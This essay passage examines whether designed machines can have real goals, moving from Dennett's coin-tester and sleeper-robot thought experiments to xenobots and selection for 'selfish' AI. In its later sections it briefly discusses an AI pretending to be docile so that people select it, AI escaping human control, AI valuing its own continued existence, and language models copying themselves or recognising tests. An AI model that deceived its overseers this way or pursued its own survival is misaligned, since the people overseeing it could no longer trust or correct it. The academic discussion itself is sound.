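A more general answer is that every organism is also built by something else, its genes. The philosopher McGinn, in *The Selfless Machine*, follows Dawkins in treating a spider's body and its web alike as devices that help the spider's genes survive. If being a phenotype ruled out goals, spiders and people would have none. The defender can reply that premise 2 mentions only the phenotypes of other *organisms*, and genes aren't organisms. That saves the premise from this objection but doesn't explain why it should matter whether an organism or a set of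 genes did the building.

### A coin tester in Panama

In the 1980s Daniel Dennett asked a similar question about meaning. Many philosophers think a book has only derived meaning, which it gets from the people who write and read it, while a person's thoughts have original meaning, which they don't get from anyone. Dennett tried to undermine this distinction with two thought experiments.

An American drinks machine contains a device that tests coins. When it accepts one, it goes into a state that we can take to mean "this is a quarter". A metal slug of the right size and weight can produce the same state, and we call that a mistake. The device is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and slugs, because its makers and users want quarters, not because of anything inside it.

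Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Ordinary machines can't distinguish the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters. If a drinks company there chooses the device to accept the local coins, the same state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and an American quarter produces a mistake, even though the device hasn't changed.

Dennett's opponents, including Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske, could accept this about a coin tester but denied that it was true of people.

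### A robot that guards a sleeper

In Dennett's second thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after it. A fixed building could be demolished to make way for a motorway, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for more than four hundred years. You will be asleep, so it must make its own plans. Other people's robots may compete with it for fuel, so it needs to work out when to cooperate with them. It might set secondary goals that take a century to reach. Another robot might even persuade it to join a cause that puts you at risk.

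If designers can't give a machine real purposes, this robot never really plans or looks for anything. Dennett replies that our own position is much like the robot's. On Dawkins's account, natural selection built organisms as survival machines for genes, so we stand to our genes roughly as the robot stands to the sleeper. The opponents' reasoning would then apply to us:

1. If something's purposes derive from whatever designed it, they aren't real purposes of its own.
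2. Natural selection designed human beings, and human purposes derive from it.
3. So human beings have no real purposes of their own.

Dennett accepts premise 2 but thinks that human purposes are real, so he rejects premise 1. A robot's purposes could then be both derived and real. He also concludes, more radically, that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person means, just as there is no fact about what the coin tester's states mean apart from its use. We can accept his point about the robot without accepting this second conclusion.

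One objection is that we can't have borrowed our purposes from natural selection, because it isn't a designer and has no foresight or purposes of its own. Dennett agrees that selection doesn't represent anything, but says it still favours things for particular reasons, as it favoured hearts for pumping and not for their rhythm.

Even so, the objection doesn't help the organism-only view much. If a process with no purposes could produce creatures that have them, it would be odd if engineers could never make things that have purposes just because they have purposes themselves.

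As a compromise, Dretske proposed that a machine couldn't have meaning of its own when it was built, but might acquire some by learning from its surroundings. This would matter for AI systems, which get most of their abilities from training. Fodor objected that there is no sharp line between learning and using what one has learned. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its own meaning, the trial and error of natural selection should be able to do the same for states an animal is born with.

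### The reply from self-maintenance

The best reply to Dennett is that it doesn't matter where purposes came from. On the organisational approach, a woman's purposes are her own because she has to keep maintaining herself, and this would be true whether evolution or an engineer had built her.

Moving the coin tester to Panama changes what counts as a mistake, because only its users have anything at stake. A bacterium has something at stake itself, since it needs food wherever it is.

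The robot is a harder case. It finds its own energy, and to last four hundred years it would almost certainly have to make replacement parts. It would then be maintaining itself much as an organism does. On Dawkins's account, our bodies maintain themselves only because this helped to preserve genes, and we still pursue things that do our genes no good. The robot could likewise come to act against the sleeper's interests, even if it maintained itself only to protect the sleeper.

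Anyone who gives this reply also stops relying on premise 2. On the self-maintenance view, today's machines lack goals because they don't maintain themselves, whether or not they belong to the human phenotype. A machine that did maintain itself could belong to that phenotype and still have goals.

### Designed bodies made of living cells

Levin's xenobots are built to a human design from living frog cells, each of which still makes its own proteins and repairs its own membrane. On the organisational approach, putting such a cell into a designed body doesn't remove whatever goals it had.

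The xenobot as a whole is harder to classify. Levin's condition is that the tools we use to study behaviour should help us predict and control the system, and a xenobot's ability to close its wounds gives some support for thinking it qualifies. The first xenobots only partly met the stricter condition of self-maintenance, because they couldn't feed and lived for about a week on the yolk stored in their cells. They also couldn't steer towards anything.

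In 2021 Sam Kriegman and his colleagues reported that some xenobots could reproduce by pushing loose stem cells into piles as they moved around a dish. Some of the piles developed into new xenobots that could do the same. The process stopped after a few generations, and the researchers had to provide the loose cells. The xenobots do copy themselves, but copying doesn't feed or repair them, so it adds little to the case that they have goals.

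### Machines that find energy and copy themselves

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) argues that a system is an agent in the strong, biological sense only if it captures energy from its surroundings, uses that energy to maintain itself by making the substances or parts it needs, and can reproduce. He thinks current AI systems don't meet this condition, because they pursue only goals that people assign.

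He also thinks a dangerous machine agent wouldn't need to be clever. One of his examples is a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If a machine like that could produce its own replacements, he suggests, it might spread like zebra mussels, which do a lot of damage without any intelligence. He proposes engineering standards to restrict machines that take energy directly from their environment, and energy audits to look for unexpected agents on the internet.

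Different existing machines meet different parts of the condition. Rovers have driven around Mars for years on solar energy they collected there, but they couldn't make a new wheel. Computer viruses copy themselves, but Hossaini notes that, as far as we know, they don't mutate spontaneously. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that two language models started running copies of themselves in many trials. The researchers had told the models to do so and given them the software tools, and the copies ran on computers that people had built and powered.

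Hossaini sometimes treats collecting energy and self-production as the same thing, which makes his proposed standards too broad. A solar-powered calculator takes energy directly from its environment but is no closer to being an agent than a battery-powered one. By his own definition, the test is what the machine does with the energy.

### Selection for selfish machines

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will also evolve by natural selection, because they vary, some varieties do better than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Since natural selection tends to favour selfish creatures, he expected it to favour selfish AI.

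Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that the evolution of dogs also meets those three conditions. Breeders have often selected dogs for meekness and obedience, and killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. So the three conditions don't tell us which traits will spread unless we also know what is doing the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich expect selfishness to evolve only if two further conditions hold. The systems must reproduce outside human control, and the selection must be blind, with no intelligent agent choosing the winners. They borrow an example from Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of a factory. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves, and each generation is deadlier than the last.

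Current AI systems are more like domestic animals, because companies generally decide which models to train, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich stress that this doesn't make them safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, as people have bred fighting dogs. They add that even an AI system that escaped human control might not undergo blind selection, because it could plan its own successors.

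A clever system might also pretend to be docile so that people would choose it. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so the possibility can't explain how selfishness first arises. This is a fair reply to an argument from natural selection, but selfishness could also arise because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, an argument they deliberately set aside.

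Their conditions concern which goals a system is likely to have, and a system could have goals without being selfish. A meek dog has goals just as a wolf does. For a machine to be an agent in a more human sense, they look for situational awareness, AI researchers' term for some grasp of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. They would call such a machine selfish if its own continued existence were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. Recent language models seem to have some situational awareness, since they can often say correctly what they are and recognise when someone is testing them, but this doesn't show that they value their own existence unconditionally.

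### Machines as inherited parts of people

Instead of becoming a separate agent, a machine might become part of a larger one. The evolutionary biologist Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers how people and AI could together form a new kind of individual, as two ancient microbes once merged to form the ancestor of our cells. He describes three routes:

- AI systems that don't reproduce could organise human affairs and so influence which people have children. By itself, this would change human evolution without creating a new individual.
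- AI systems that do reproduce and evolve could form partnerships with people, until each partner depended on the other.
- People could make AI systems that children inherit from their parents as part of their normal development.

Rainey's simplest example of the third route is a society in which everyone must have an AI device and parents pass theirs on to their children. He requires this transmission to be reliable. Children would then inherit devices along with genes, and if families with different devices had different numbers of children, selection could act on the combination.

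Rainey says dams and tools don't meet this condition because each generation has to rebuild them. That isn't quite true of dams, since most of the beaver dams and ponds that a naturalist mapped in Michigan in 1868 were still recognisable about 150 years later. But young beavers usually leave home, so a dam doesn't pass from each parent to each of its offspring, and his main point still holds.

The bare condition seems too easy to meet, though. Some families have handed down farms for centuries, and a good farm can help people raise more children, but a farmer and a farm don't make a new kind of organism. Rainey's further suggestion that the AI might become necessary for normal development helps to exclude such cases. It also isn't clear how the example would work for a child whose parents had different devices.

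Today's AI systems don't meet the condition, however often people use them. Children usually get their devices and software from companies, so a child's AI system needn't resemble the one her parents grew up with. Rainey compares AI with language, which every child acquires and human societies can't do without, but which has no evolutionary interests apart from ours.

If his third route did lead to a new individual, it would fit the organism-only view surprisingly well. The AI would be a part, with functions in the whole, and the combined individual would be the candidate for having goals. His second route might have the same result, because an AI system that began as an independent partner could lose much of what had made it a candidate for goals of its own, as the free-living ancestors of mitochondria did.
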